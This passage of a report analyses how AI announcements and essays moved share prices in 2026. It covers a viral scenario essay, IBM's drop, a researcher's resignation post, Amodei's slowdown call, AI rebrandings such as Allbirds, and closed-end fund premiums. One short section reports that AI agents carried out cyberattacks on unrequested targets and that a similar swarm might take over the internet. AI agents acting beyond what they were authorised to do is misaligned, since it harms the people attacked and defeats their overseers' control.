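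Tariffs do not explain the pattern of falls well, because software and card companies import very little. Moore, Dequadros and Puckette (2026), writing for clients of the bank Citi in *CIO Weekly Bulletin*, also expected the average tariff to be lower in 2026 after the ruling, even with the new tariffs. Uncertainty about trade could still have made investors demand a higher return on all risky shares. If the software fund has a beta of 1.3, the fall in the Dow accounts for about 2.2 percentage points of its loss and leaves an abnormal return of about −2.5 per cent.

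The essay does not account for all of that remainder. Security shares were still falling after Anthropic announced its code scanner on Friday. Moore and colleagues also expected private lenders' exposure to software to keep investors nervous, so a central step in the scenario was already a common worry.

### IBM and COBOL

IBM's shares fell 13.2 per cent on Monday, their biggest one-day drop since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). Van Geelen and Shah had not mentioned IBM, but Anthropic had published a post that day about COBOL, a 1959 programming language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM's mainframe computers. Anthropic wrote that updating a COBOL system had once taken "armies of consultants" several years, and that its Claude Code tool could automate most of the work of exploring and analysing the code.

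Cheaper updates could hurt IBM if customers used them to move off its mainframes or paid its consultants less. But they could also help customers keep their mainframes for longer. IBM itself had launched an AI tool for translating COBOL in 2023, so the main news, as with the legal plug-ins, was that Anthropic had taken an interest.

The Dow's 800-point fall includes the effect of Anthropic's post on IBM's shares, so it can't all be attributed to the essay. The index adds up the prices of 30 shares and divides the total by a fixed number, so a one-dollar fall in any of them takes about six points off it. If IBM's shares cost about $250 beforehand, they lost $33 and took about 200 points off the Dow.

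The two posts are also hard to separate in the three-day study of companies that update old business software, because the study's window includes Monday and because van Geelen and Shah had predicted that India's big software-services companies would face a wave of cancelled contracts.

### Comparing named and unnamed companies

Comparing companies named in the essay with similar unnamed ones can separate the essay's effect from some of this confounding news. Tariffs and fear of war should affect two similar card companies about equally, whether or not the essay named them. Suppose that the named card companies fell 6 per cent on Monday, similar unnamed ones fell 4 per cent, and shares in unrelated industries with the same beta fell 2 per cent. The market would then account for 2 points of the 6, worry about card companies in general for another 2, and being named for the last 2.

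Investors who accepted the argument about card fees had reason to sell the unnamed companies too, so a large industry effect would suggest that they were acting on the argument, whereas a large effect of being named would suggest that they were selling whatever they had just read about. But van Geelen and Shah presumably named the companies they thought most exposed, and investors may reasonably have agreed. Chance could also produce a gap of a point or two between named and unnamed companies, since the list included only about a dozen large American companies, all trading on the same morning.

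Differences within the list might be more revealing. In the scenario, Visa and Mastercard both fall after the same bad news, but Visa recovers part of its loss because it is better prepared for stablecoins, and American Express fares worse than either. Investors who had followed this reasoning should have sold American Express most and Visa least, while those reacting only to the names should have treated all three much the same. The essay also has Discover's shares dropping in 2027, but Capital One had bought Discover in May 2025, so there were no Discover shares left to fall.

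If naming companies only attracted attention to them, any gap between named and unnamed companies should have closed over the following weeks. The wider shock seems to have passed quickly, since The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reported a week later that the post had "briefly" shaken Wall Street. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and oil prices jumped. Culpium's *Ray Dalio, Citrini and the KOSPI's Plunge* recorded a 12 per cent fall in South Korea's share index the following Wednesday, although South Korea was one of the economies that prospered in the scenario. This leaves only four trading days before the war, from Tuesday to Friday, in which to look for a reversal.

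### The economists' objections

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply on the Tuesday by its strategist Frank Flight. Its title, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), mocked the original. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) went through the reply point by point.

Flight's most important objection was to what Van Geelen and Shah called "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. Flight argued that when AI lowers a company's costs, either its prices fall and customers can buy more, or its profits rise and somebody spends, invests or pays tax on them. For demand to collapse, wages would have to collapse and the owners of capital would have to spend nothing.

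In the essay's example, a company pays its staff $30 million less. Of that, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. If the staff would have spent 90 per cent of the money and the new recipients spend 60 per cent, total spending falls by $9 million, a third of the $27 million that the staff no longer spend. A similar fall across the economy could still cause a recession, but governments and central banks have ways of replacing lost demand.

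Lichtenberg also reported a historical precedent in the essay's favour. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Analysts at Bank of America had noticed profits similarly rising relative to wages in the United States. The precedent makes stagnant wages more plausible, but it doesn't support a crash, because Britain's economy kept growing throughout.

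Krugman saw one way AI could cause a recession. If the people and companies that lost from it were deep in debt, they would have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He found no evidence for this. But the second half of van Geelen and Shah's story depends on debt, and Krugman did not discuss their point about life insurers and private loans. He has the better case on mortgages, because borrowers with large deposits and excellent credit records are among the least likely to default.

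Flight's figures on jobs are weaker evidence than his accounting. Advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before, and daily use of generative AI at work was stable. Lichtenberg contrasted these figures with a claim that software jobs were already collapsing, but the scenario dates the collapse in job advertisements to the last two months of 2026, which figures from early 2026 cannot refute. Employment at American software publishers is stronger evidence, because it was still close to its peak in August 2026 and the scenario's first layoffs begin early in 2026.

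Flight also argued that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than companies now use. If that made computing more expensive than people for some tasks, companies would keep the people. Van Geelen and Shah had missed this real limit on replacing workers. Its strength depends on how quickly models become cheaper to run, and DeepSeek's prices in 2025 had shown that running costs can fall suddenly.

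CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* collected further replies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that prices would fall as fast as wages, which would leave people richer. He added that AI as capable as the essay assumed would probably become superintelligent, and that unemployment would then not be the main concern. The economist Marco Annunziata believed investors feared the opposite, that AI would take too long to repay the money spent on it.

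Most of these objections are about the whole economy and give DoorDash shareholders little reassurance. Flight relied partly on companies passing their savings on to customers, but DoorDash would lose its profits through those lower prices. Krugman thought the essay exaggerated, but he accepted that technology can wipe out an industry quickly, as streaming did to video rental shops. The case for selling the middlemen the essay named was therefore better than the case for selling the whole market.

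### Why an essay without new facts might move prices

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction. Krugman compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which thousands of Americans mistook for news of a Martian invasion. Welles's listeners were ready to panic because they had lived through the Depression and could see a war coming. Krugman thought investors in February 2026 were in a similar state.

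The comparison fits the mood better than it fits what people believed. Some of Welles's listeners thought that Martians had landed, while investors must have known that the essay's June 2028 scenario was set in the future. Krugman wrote that the essay "may have played a role" in Monday's fall, and later admitted that he didn't know whether it had (Krugman, in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*).

Van Geelen described his essay as a trigger for investors who were already tense about geopolitics, tariffs and software. Greenberg's *How Dangerous Is This Market?* similarly argued that the market had long been ready to react to the next headline. This would explain how a large fall could follow an essay with no news in it. But if investors only wanted an excuse to sell, the essay's content should hardly have affected which shares they sold. None of the product announcements earlier in February had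 threatened card or food delivery companies. Shares in both fell the day after van Geelen and Shah explained how AI could hurt these businesses.

So at least some sellers were probably acting on the argument, which could have informed them even without new facts. But the essay's origin weakens the case that it did. Van Geelen told Odd Lots that he had noticed software shares, financial technology, private equity and bonds all moving in similar directions, and had written a scenario to explain why. The essay was partly an interpretation of recent prices, so an investor who found it persuasive because it fitted those prices, and then sold, was counting the same evidence twice.

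The size of the market's fall does not suggest hysteria. If the crisis would reduce share prices by 38 per cent, a fall of 1.7 per cent implies that investors raised its probability by about 4.5 percentage points. Someone who had never considered the crisis and then accepted van Geelen's estimate of 10 to 15 per cent would have valued shares 4 to 6 per cent lower. But the essay contained arguments and invented headlines with very little evidence, so any large increase in the probability is hard to justify unless investors had previously neglected the risk.

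Thompson (2026), in *Nobody Knows Anything*, concluded from the episode that no one knows how the next few years will go. When investors have so little evidence, they can easily give a vivid, detailed story more weight than it deserves. Each condition a story adds makes it less likely that the whole story will come true. If each of the four steps in the scenario had a 60 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be 13 per cent, which is about what van Geelen said.

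### The authors' account and their investments

According to Oninvest, Van Geelen told Bloomberg that the reaction surprised him and that he would not have made the essay free if he had foreseen it. His firm believes that "narratives drive markets more than any other factor", as quoted by Literary Hub, so he had more reason than most people to foresee the reaction. Citrini sells subscriptions, so it benefits from attention whichever way prices move.

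The essay disclosed no positions. Van Geelen said afterwards that Citrini's own benchmark portfolio was not designed for a financial crisis. The firm continued to recommend AI hardware, which is consistent with a scenario in which data-centre spending continues. On 12 March it told readers that its list of optical-networking shares had more than tripled since it first published the list. Within six weeks of the essay, Citrini Research was also arguing that investors selling software shares had thrown out some useful companies "with the bathwater".

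Van Geelen and Shah thanked Sam Koppelman of Hunterbrook in their acknowledgements for proofreading the essay. Hunterbrook has an affiliated fund, which bet against AMD nine months later. Someone connected to a trading firm therefore read the essay before the public did, but that is not evidence that the fund traded on it.

The reported holdings of Shah's investment firm, Lotus Technology Management, fell by 85 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, from about $180 million to $27 million, according to Blarkad's *Lotus Technology Management, LP* (2026). The firm's largest sales included shares in the clothing companies Victoria's Secret and Abercrombie & Fitch, which would suffer if well-paid people stopped spending, and its largest purchase was a fund of chip shares. These trades fit the essay, but Lotus also bought shares in the retailer Ross Stores and the hotel company Hilton, which also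 depend on consumer spending. The filing gives holdings only at the end of the quarter and leaves out short positions, so it cannot show whether Shah sold before he published or made money from Monday's falls.

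## A researcher's resignation post and the call for a slowdown, September 2026

Unlike Van Geelen and Shah, the people who called for the AI industry to slow down in September 2026 had control over what leading AI companies would do next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, supported him over the weekend. On Monday, chip shares fell in Asia, Europe and the United States.

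Four days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation in a post that reached about 170 million views. Some reports treated it as the cause of Monday's fall, but the New York market was open for three days between the post and the essay, and prices on those days give some idea of the post's own effect.

### From Jacob Coxon's post to Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building an AI model. On Tuesday 8 September he wrote on X that he had left Anthropic, and that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said both were "gambling with our lives". He published the post at 8:04 p.m. in New York, according to the time encoded in its identification number, four hours after the stock market had closed. In one of six follow-up posts, he suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might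 be necessary.

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but attracted much less attention. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports about 6 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post had 169 million by Sunday 13 September.

paddo credits the difference to colleagues who agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track. He replied within seven and a half hours, because Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported his answer at 3:33 a.m. New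 York time. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution.

Zvi Mowshowitz described this as a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they already held once they see others do so. It is nearly the opposite of an information cascade, because each colleague who spoke up added some evidence of what people inside the labs believed. The replies were more informative than the same number of reposts by strangers.

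In his essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

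He told CNN on Sunday that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The post may therefore have affected share prices indirectly, by pushing executives to respond. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report, described the events in that order. But Amodei is unlikely to have drawn up the whole plan in four days, so Coxon may have influenced its timing more than its content.

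### Prices between the post and the essay

The closing levels below come from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), or are calculated from the daily and weekly changes they reported.

| Close of trading | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 September | 7,718.60 | 26,506.99 |
| Wednesday 9 September, first session after the post | 7,636.36 | 26,253.34 |
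| Thursday 10 September | 7,591.70 | 26,081.72 |
| Friday 11 September | 7,656.98 | 26,333.03 |
| Monday 14 September, first session after the essay | 7,619.98 | 26,186.41 |

Shares fell on the Wednesday and the Thursday, but Thursday's loss was the S&P 500's fourth in a row, and two of the four came before Coxon posted. The war with Iran had pushed the price of oil above $108 a barrel, and bond yields were rising because investors feared inflation.

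The Nasdaq, which is full of technology companies, also fell less than two other indexes, though a scare about AI should have hit it hardest. Over the week to Thursday's close, it lost 1.6 per cent, while the Dow lost 2.5 per cent and an index of smaller companies lost 2.8 per cent.

By Thursday 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On Friday the Nasdaq rose by almost 1 per cent, and it ended the week slightly above Wednesday's close. An index can stay flat while a few of its shares fall, so Nvidia may have done worse than the Nasdaq. Still, there is remarkably little sign of any effect on share prices, given how many people saw the posts.

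Perhaps investors learned nothing they could use from Coxon, because his accusation that his employers were reckless gave little indication of how many chips they would order. Hubinger's estimate, if investors had believed it, should have affected the share price of every company. A 10 per cent chance of extinction in ten years is about 1 per cent a year. In the first example in this report, where a share costs $100 at a required return of 8 per cent, adding 1 percentage point for that risk, assumed to continue for ever, lowers the price to $80. But the risk would be a reason to spend the money now, not to move it from Nvidia into bonds. Share prices clearly did not reflect the estimate, either because investors disagreed with it or because they saw no point in planning for extinction.

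### The sell-off on Monday 14 September

Asian markets were the first to open after the essay. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2 per cent before recovering slightly, according to 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026). Investors reacted at the first opportunity, whereas they had taken a week to react to DeepSeek's R1 and two trading days to react to Anthropic's plug-ins.

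The table's figures for SoftBank and Nvidia come from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The figures for ASML, Micron and AMD come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and the figure for SK Hynix comes from 凤凰网. The last four rows give late-morning New York prices, which Roytburg (2026) reported at 11:26 in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

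| Company | Role in AI | Move on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | About −5% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| Amazon | Buys chips for its data centres | −1.6% |
| Meta | Buys chips for its data centres | About +1.4% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips for its data centres | +1.6% |
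| Alphabet | Buys chips for its data centres | Almost +2% |

The Nasdaq lost 0.6 per cent, after being down 1.3 per cent earlier in the day. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Alphabet's and Meta's gains probably lasted until the close, because communication services, the S&P 500 sector they dominate, finished up 2.79 per cent.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving quickly, the large cloud companies have to keep building data centres. If it slows, they can stop building. Their capital expenditure then falls while revenue from existing customers continues, which leaves more cash for shareholders. He compared this to Amazon, which built fewer warehouses after the pandemic and saw its cash flow surge.

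Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year after running costs and spends $80 billion of it on new data centres. If it halves that spending, its spare cash rises from $20 billion to $60 billion, while its suppliers lose $40 billion in sales. The cloud company's shareholders gain only if the cancelled data centres would have been worth less than the $40 billion they would have cost. If those data centres would have earned profits worth $50 billion today, shareholders lose $10 billion.

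The rise in Alphabet's and Microsoft's share prices suggests that some investors thought part of the spending was wasteful. This is plausible because a company in a race may build a data centre mainly to keep up with rivals that are building for the same reason. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind.

Dan Ives, the Wedbush analyst, gave a different reason why companies such as Meta might gain. They could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. But he didn't think spending was in danger, so his account doesn't explain why chip shares fell. Luria's account explains both that fall and the gains at companies such as Meta.

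The details mostly fit Luria's account too. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply electrical equipment for data centres, also fell. Memory makers fell further than Nvidia. Their products are nearly interchangeable, so even a small surplus can push memory prices down sharply. Amazon and TSMC fit badly. Luria had named Amazon among the companies that could stop building, and TSMC lost only 1.2 per cent even though it makes Nvidia's chips.

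Other news that day was bad for nearly all shares. Oil prices were still rising, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5 per cent, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise on Wednesday at 88 per cent. This news can help explain why the market fell, but not why chip makers fell while their largest customers rose.

This is good evidence that investors were acting on the idea of a slowdown rather than selling everything connected with AI. Some of the selling was indiscriminate at first. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were all slightly down before the New York market opened, but two of the three were up within two hours of the opening.

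SoftBank's fall is much harder to attribute to the essay. Altman had also told Fortune, in an interview published on the Saturday, that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public. Choe noted that this delayed a possible large inflow of cash for SoftBank. The delay may also have hurt chip makers, because OpenAI would have to wait for a large source of money to spend on computing. But the delay was partly connected to the slowdown, since concern about safety was one of Altman's reasons for waiting.

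### Why it mattered who called for a slowdown

Amodei, Altman and Musk help decide how many chips their companies buy, so when they say they want to slow down, investors learn something about those companies' plans, even if the reasons are poor. An outsider who predicts that AI companies will buy fewer chips can offer only an argument for investors to judge. An Nvidia shareholder who thought the fear of AI swarms was absurd still had reason to worry that three of the people who buy the most computing shared it.

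Their agreement also mattered because no laboratory wants to slow down alone. Coxon had described Anthropic as "locked in a race" because it expected nobody else to behave responsibly. If each of three companies would slow down only if the others did, public support from all three makes an agreement to slow down more likely than a statement by one of them, which changes little.

However, executives can say such things without meaning them. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training, and said that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an interest in a slower race, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. But warning about its own product a few weeks before a share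 sale is unlikely to attract shareholders, which makes the company's warning a little more credible.

Even a sincere slowdown might not have reduced chip sales by much. A laboratory that uses half its computing to develop new models and half to serve customers would need 10 per cent less computing if it developed models a fifth more slowly. It might then use the spare computing for safety research, which is what Amodei wanted the extra time for.

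The plan also needed government support, because some agreements between competitors might be illegal. President Trump had played down the risks on Sunday and insisted that the United States stay ahead of China, so investors knew before the market opened on Monday that this support was unlikely.

This suggests that the chance of a real slowdown had increased only slightly, and the size of Nvidia's fall is consistent with that. With a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −3.4 + 1.0 = −2.4 per cent, about a sixth of its abnormal return in the DeepSeek sell-off. If a coordinated slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 40 per cent, investors had raised the probability of a slowdown by 6 percentage points, which seems a reasonable response to what the three men said.

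### David Sacks and the charge of coordination

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, suspected that Coxon's post had not spread naturally. His main argument was that Coxon had never posted before and that an unknown person is very unlikely to get more than 100 million views on a first attempt (Prior, 2026, *Viral AI Doom Post Sparks Market Fear And Regulatory Capture Concerns*). AI safety groups had promoted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for ten weeks at most, having joined in July, and some reports said three weeks.

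Some coordination clearly took place. paddo confirms that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, published on the conservative website RedState on 25 September, Smith (2026) wrote that new reporting showed a public relations firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If so, his denial was misleading, and his account of the publicity is less trustworthy.

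paddo replies that the Journal's article was an ordinary press embargo, where a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. The article also weakens Sacks's argument about probability. Coxon may have been unknown on X, but by the time he posted, a national newspaper had already told its readers about him. Three accounts might give a post a good start, but they cannot supply 170 million views. Hubinger and the other colleagues who backed him had much more to do with that.

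The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) made a more careful case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere, but argued that Coxon had it long before he worked at either laboratory. He described the post as part of a media strategy by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and often worries about AI. If he is right, the post was weaker evidence about conditions inside the companies, because Coxon did not form his opinion there. But this objection does not apply to Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon while still employed at Anthropic.

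Greed is an unlikely motive. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Sacks's podcast, All-In, also floated the theory that the leading AI companies were behind the panic because they wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. The theory fits Amodei's essay better than Coxon's post, which it fits poorly because Coxon accused two of those companies of endangering everyone and suggested temporarily banning their main activity. On 18 September, Sacks (2026) attacked the proposed evaluators in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* as "unfireable EA minders" who would control AI companies from within.

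The other side of the argument also had organised promotion. In November, a group that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies published Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment.

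The effect of coordination on share prices depends largely on who was coordinating. If ten commentators arrange to repeat one claim, a reader who counts ten sources makes the same mistake traders made with the false tariff headline. But if the heads of competing laboratories arrange to speak on the same weekend, they show that they can agree on something, which makes a joint slowdown more likely. Besides, whatever Coxon's supporters did to promote his post, the market had three days to react to it and hardly did.

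### Prices and spending afterwards

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on Wednesday 16 September, and the Dow fell 631 points. Dittman (2026) reported in *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates* that shares had been steady until the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, began to speak. Shares rallied on Thursday and were mixed on Friday, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mixed Following Choppy Trading Day* (2026). A week later, a strong economic report raised new worries about inflation, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026) attributed that day's pressure on shares to the bond market.

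The S&P 500 reached a record high on about 6 October, going by ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). That record must have been at least 1.3 per cent above the close on Monday 14 September, because the index had been that much higher ten days before that close. So the market as a whole recovered from Monday's loss in about three weeks, before the larger fall in AI shares that began in October. The recovery is poor evidence that the sellers of chip shares had overreacted, because the index had lost only 0.5 per cent, and interest rates and the economy affected it far more in those weeks than anything Amodei had written.

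There is little sign that the call for a slowdown reduced spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic went ahead with its share sale that month. It would have had less use for the money if it had expected to need much less computing.

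Luria's doubts were therefore well founded, at least for the first two months. But sellers who had raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by only 6 percentage points probably also expected the spending to continue.

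## Shares and funds bought for their AI label

When chip shares fell after Amodei's essay, nobody could measure how wrong Nvidia's price was because nobody knew exactly what the company was worth. Investors have a firmer benchmark for some securities. A company that changes its name still has the same business. A listed fund publishes an estimate of what its holdings are worth, and a newly listed company has an issue price that large investors accepted the night before.

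### Companies that changed their names

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that switched to internet names, such as those ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. Their shares had abnormal returns of about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement of the name change.

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau found large share-price gains among companies that took internet-related names, regardless of how involved the companies were with the internet. If investors had been inferring from the new name that a company was moving into a better business, companies that really were moving onto the internet should have gained much more than those that only changed their names.

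They found no later reversal, but this is weak evidence that the new prices were right. The latest name changes in their sample came eight months before internet shares peaked, so few buyers had yet had reason to be disappointed. After the crash, companies started to remove ".com" from their names. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) found abnormal returns around those announcements too, of about 64 per cent over 60 days.

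The best-known later case is Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017, during a cryptocurrency boom. Its shares jumped 200 per cent overnight and the SEC opened an investigation, according to Footwear Magazine. The blockchain business never started operating. In 2021 the SEC charged three people with insider trading, alleging that one had bought 35,000 shares after a tip and sold them within two hours of the announcement for a profit of more than $160,000. Such a trade required only the belief that other people would buy the shares when they saw the new name.

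### Allbirds

Allbirds, an American maker of wool trainers, was worth more than $4 billion soon after it listed in 2021. Its revenue fell from $298 million in 2022 to $152 million in 2025. On 15 April 2026, days before it was due to close down, it announced plans to sell the shoe business, rent out AI chips and call itself NewBird AI. Its shares ended the day up 582 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026).

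Footwear Magazine valued the company at about $21 million the day before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, the shares reached $24.31 and closed at $16.99, which implies a previous price of about $2.49 and a new market value of about $143 million. The announcement therefore added about $122 million.

Allbirds had no AI products, no experience of data centres and no staff who bought chips, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. According to Quartz (2026), it had an agreement with an unnamed investor for $50 million of convertible financing, which is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares.

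The loan cannot explain the gain in Allbirds' share price. Borrowing $50 million to buy chips adds as much debt as it does assets, so shareholders profit only if the company can earn more from the chips than they cost. Allbirds had no obvious advantage in doing this over anyone else who could borrow the same amount. Analysts expected the four technology companies to spend a combined $475 billion in 2026, which is more than $50 million an hour.

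The rise seems too large even if buyers saw the shares as a small chance of a large payoff. A gain of about $122 million would be fair if the plan had a one in eight chance of producing a business worth $1 billion to the existing shareholders. But a business of that size would need far more than $50 million, and the people who supplied the rest would want most of the profit. One in eight also seems much too high for a shoe company with no relevant staff.

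By June, Allbirds had sold the shoe business and changed its name again, to Smartbird. It had also hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run an AI computing company, as chief executive and doubled the financing to $100 million. The shares rose 52 per cent, according to *Allbirds Rebrands to Smartbird, Boosts Financing to $100M as Shares Surge 52%*. Investors had better reasons to buy than in April, because her experience and the larger loan make the plan more likely to work. April's buyers could still have been at a loss, though. If the shares had halved from $16.99 before then, a 52 per cent rise would have taken them only to $12.91.

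Like EntreMed, Allbirds is an extreme case. To find the usual reaction, a study like Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau's would have to include every company that took an AI name, even those whose shares did not move.

### Being named by OpenAI or Anthropic

Share prices have also jumped when a leading AI company mentioned another company. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in September 2025 that "everyone is going a little crazy" about partnerships, according to ThinkAdvisor. In the week of the Citrini essay, Anthropic moved several companies' share prices just by naming them during a livestreamed event.

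Two cases from 6 October 2025 show how much such mentions can differ. AMD's shares rose about 24 per cent after OpenAI agreed to buy enough of its AI chips to use six gigawatts of power. AMD expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue from the deal. In return, it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each if the two companies met certain targets. Investors could at least estimate the sales and subtract the cost of the shares.

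On the same day, Sam Altman mentioned the design-software company Figma while presenting apps that run inside ChatGPT, and its shares rose about 7 per cent. Figma had not announced a large order, but access to ChatGPT's users could still be valuable, and OpenAI's choice of Figma for a demonstration was a small sign that OpenAI thought the product worked well. However, OpenAI could add a competing design app the following week with little effort, whereas a customer that has designed data centres around AMD's chips cannot switch so easily.

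Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, said older software companies could benefit from building on Anthropic's models. If that is right, an AI company's interest in an industry can be good or bad news for the companies in it. Investors sold software shares in February because they saw Anthropic as a competitor, but a software company that Anthropic named as a partner could gain from the same technology.

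### False claims about AI

Regulators can act against companies that lie about their use of AI, a practice lawyers call AI washing. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges. Delphia had claimed that its AI system used clients' data to predict which companies would do well, but it had not built such a system.

In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $40 million from investors and told them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines completed them by hand, and the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

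These cases provide little evidence about share prices because none of the three firms was listed. A fourth firm, Presto Automation, was listed and sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had claimed its system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. A fall in Presto's share price would still be hard to interpret, because the company was also running out of money.

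Allbirds said openly that it was a shoe company planning to enter a new industry, and investors bought the shares anyway. Fraud law protects people who rely on false statements, so it doesn't help investors who overpay after an accurate disclosure.

### Why a fund's price can differ from its value

An ordinary mutual fund will buy back its shares at any time for the value of the assets behind them, so nobody sells those shares for much less. A closed-end fund issues a fixed number of shares, and investors can get their money out only by selling to someone else on a stock exchange, at whatever price that buyer will pay. The fund trades at a premium when the price is above the value of its assets per share, and at a discount when it is below.

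Lee, Shleifer and Thaler (1991), in *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle*, argued that the gap between a closed-end fund's share price and the value of its assets measures the mood of small investors, who owned most of these funds' shares in the United States. Professional investors mostly set the prices of the assets inside the funds. When small investors become optimistic, they bid up the fund much more than its assets, so the premium grows or the discount shrinks. Because nobody can predict the next change of mood, the fund is riskier to own than its assets and normally trades at a discount.

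If their argument is right, discounts on different funds should rise and fall together even when the funds own different assets, and they do. Managers should start new funds when small investors are willing to overpay, and new funds do tend to appear when existing ones trade at premiums or small discounts. Shares in small companies, which individuals also own, should do well when discounts shrink. Lee, Shleifer and Thaler found that they did, but Chen, Kan and Miller (1993) argued that the relationship was weak and depended on the period.

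Fees are the main alternative explanation. A charge of 2.5 per cent a year takes about 22 per cent of a fund's value over ten years, so a buyer may reasonably insist on a discount. But fees hardly change from month to month, and they cannot justify a premium.

### Destiny Tech100

Destiny Tech100 is a closed-end fund that owns stakes in private technology companies. It listed in New York in March 2024, and within two weeks its shares had touched $105. Its last published asset value was $4.84 a share, so the premium was:

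105 / 4.84 − 1 = 20.7, or about 2,070 per cent

The published value of the fund's assets was three months old, and private companies' values are only estimates. Even so, the assets would have had to be worth about 22 times the published value to justify the price.

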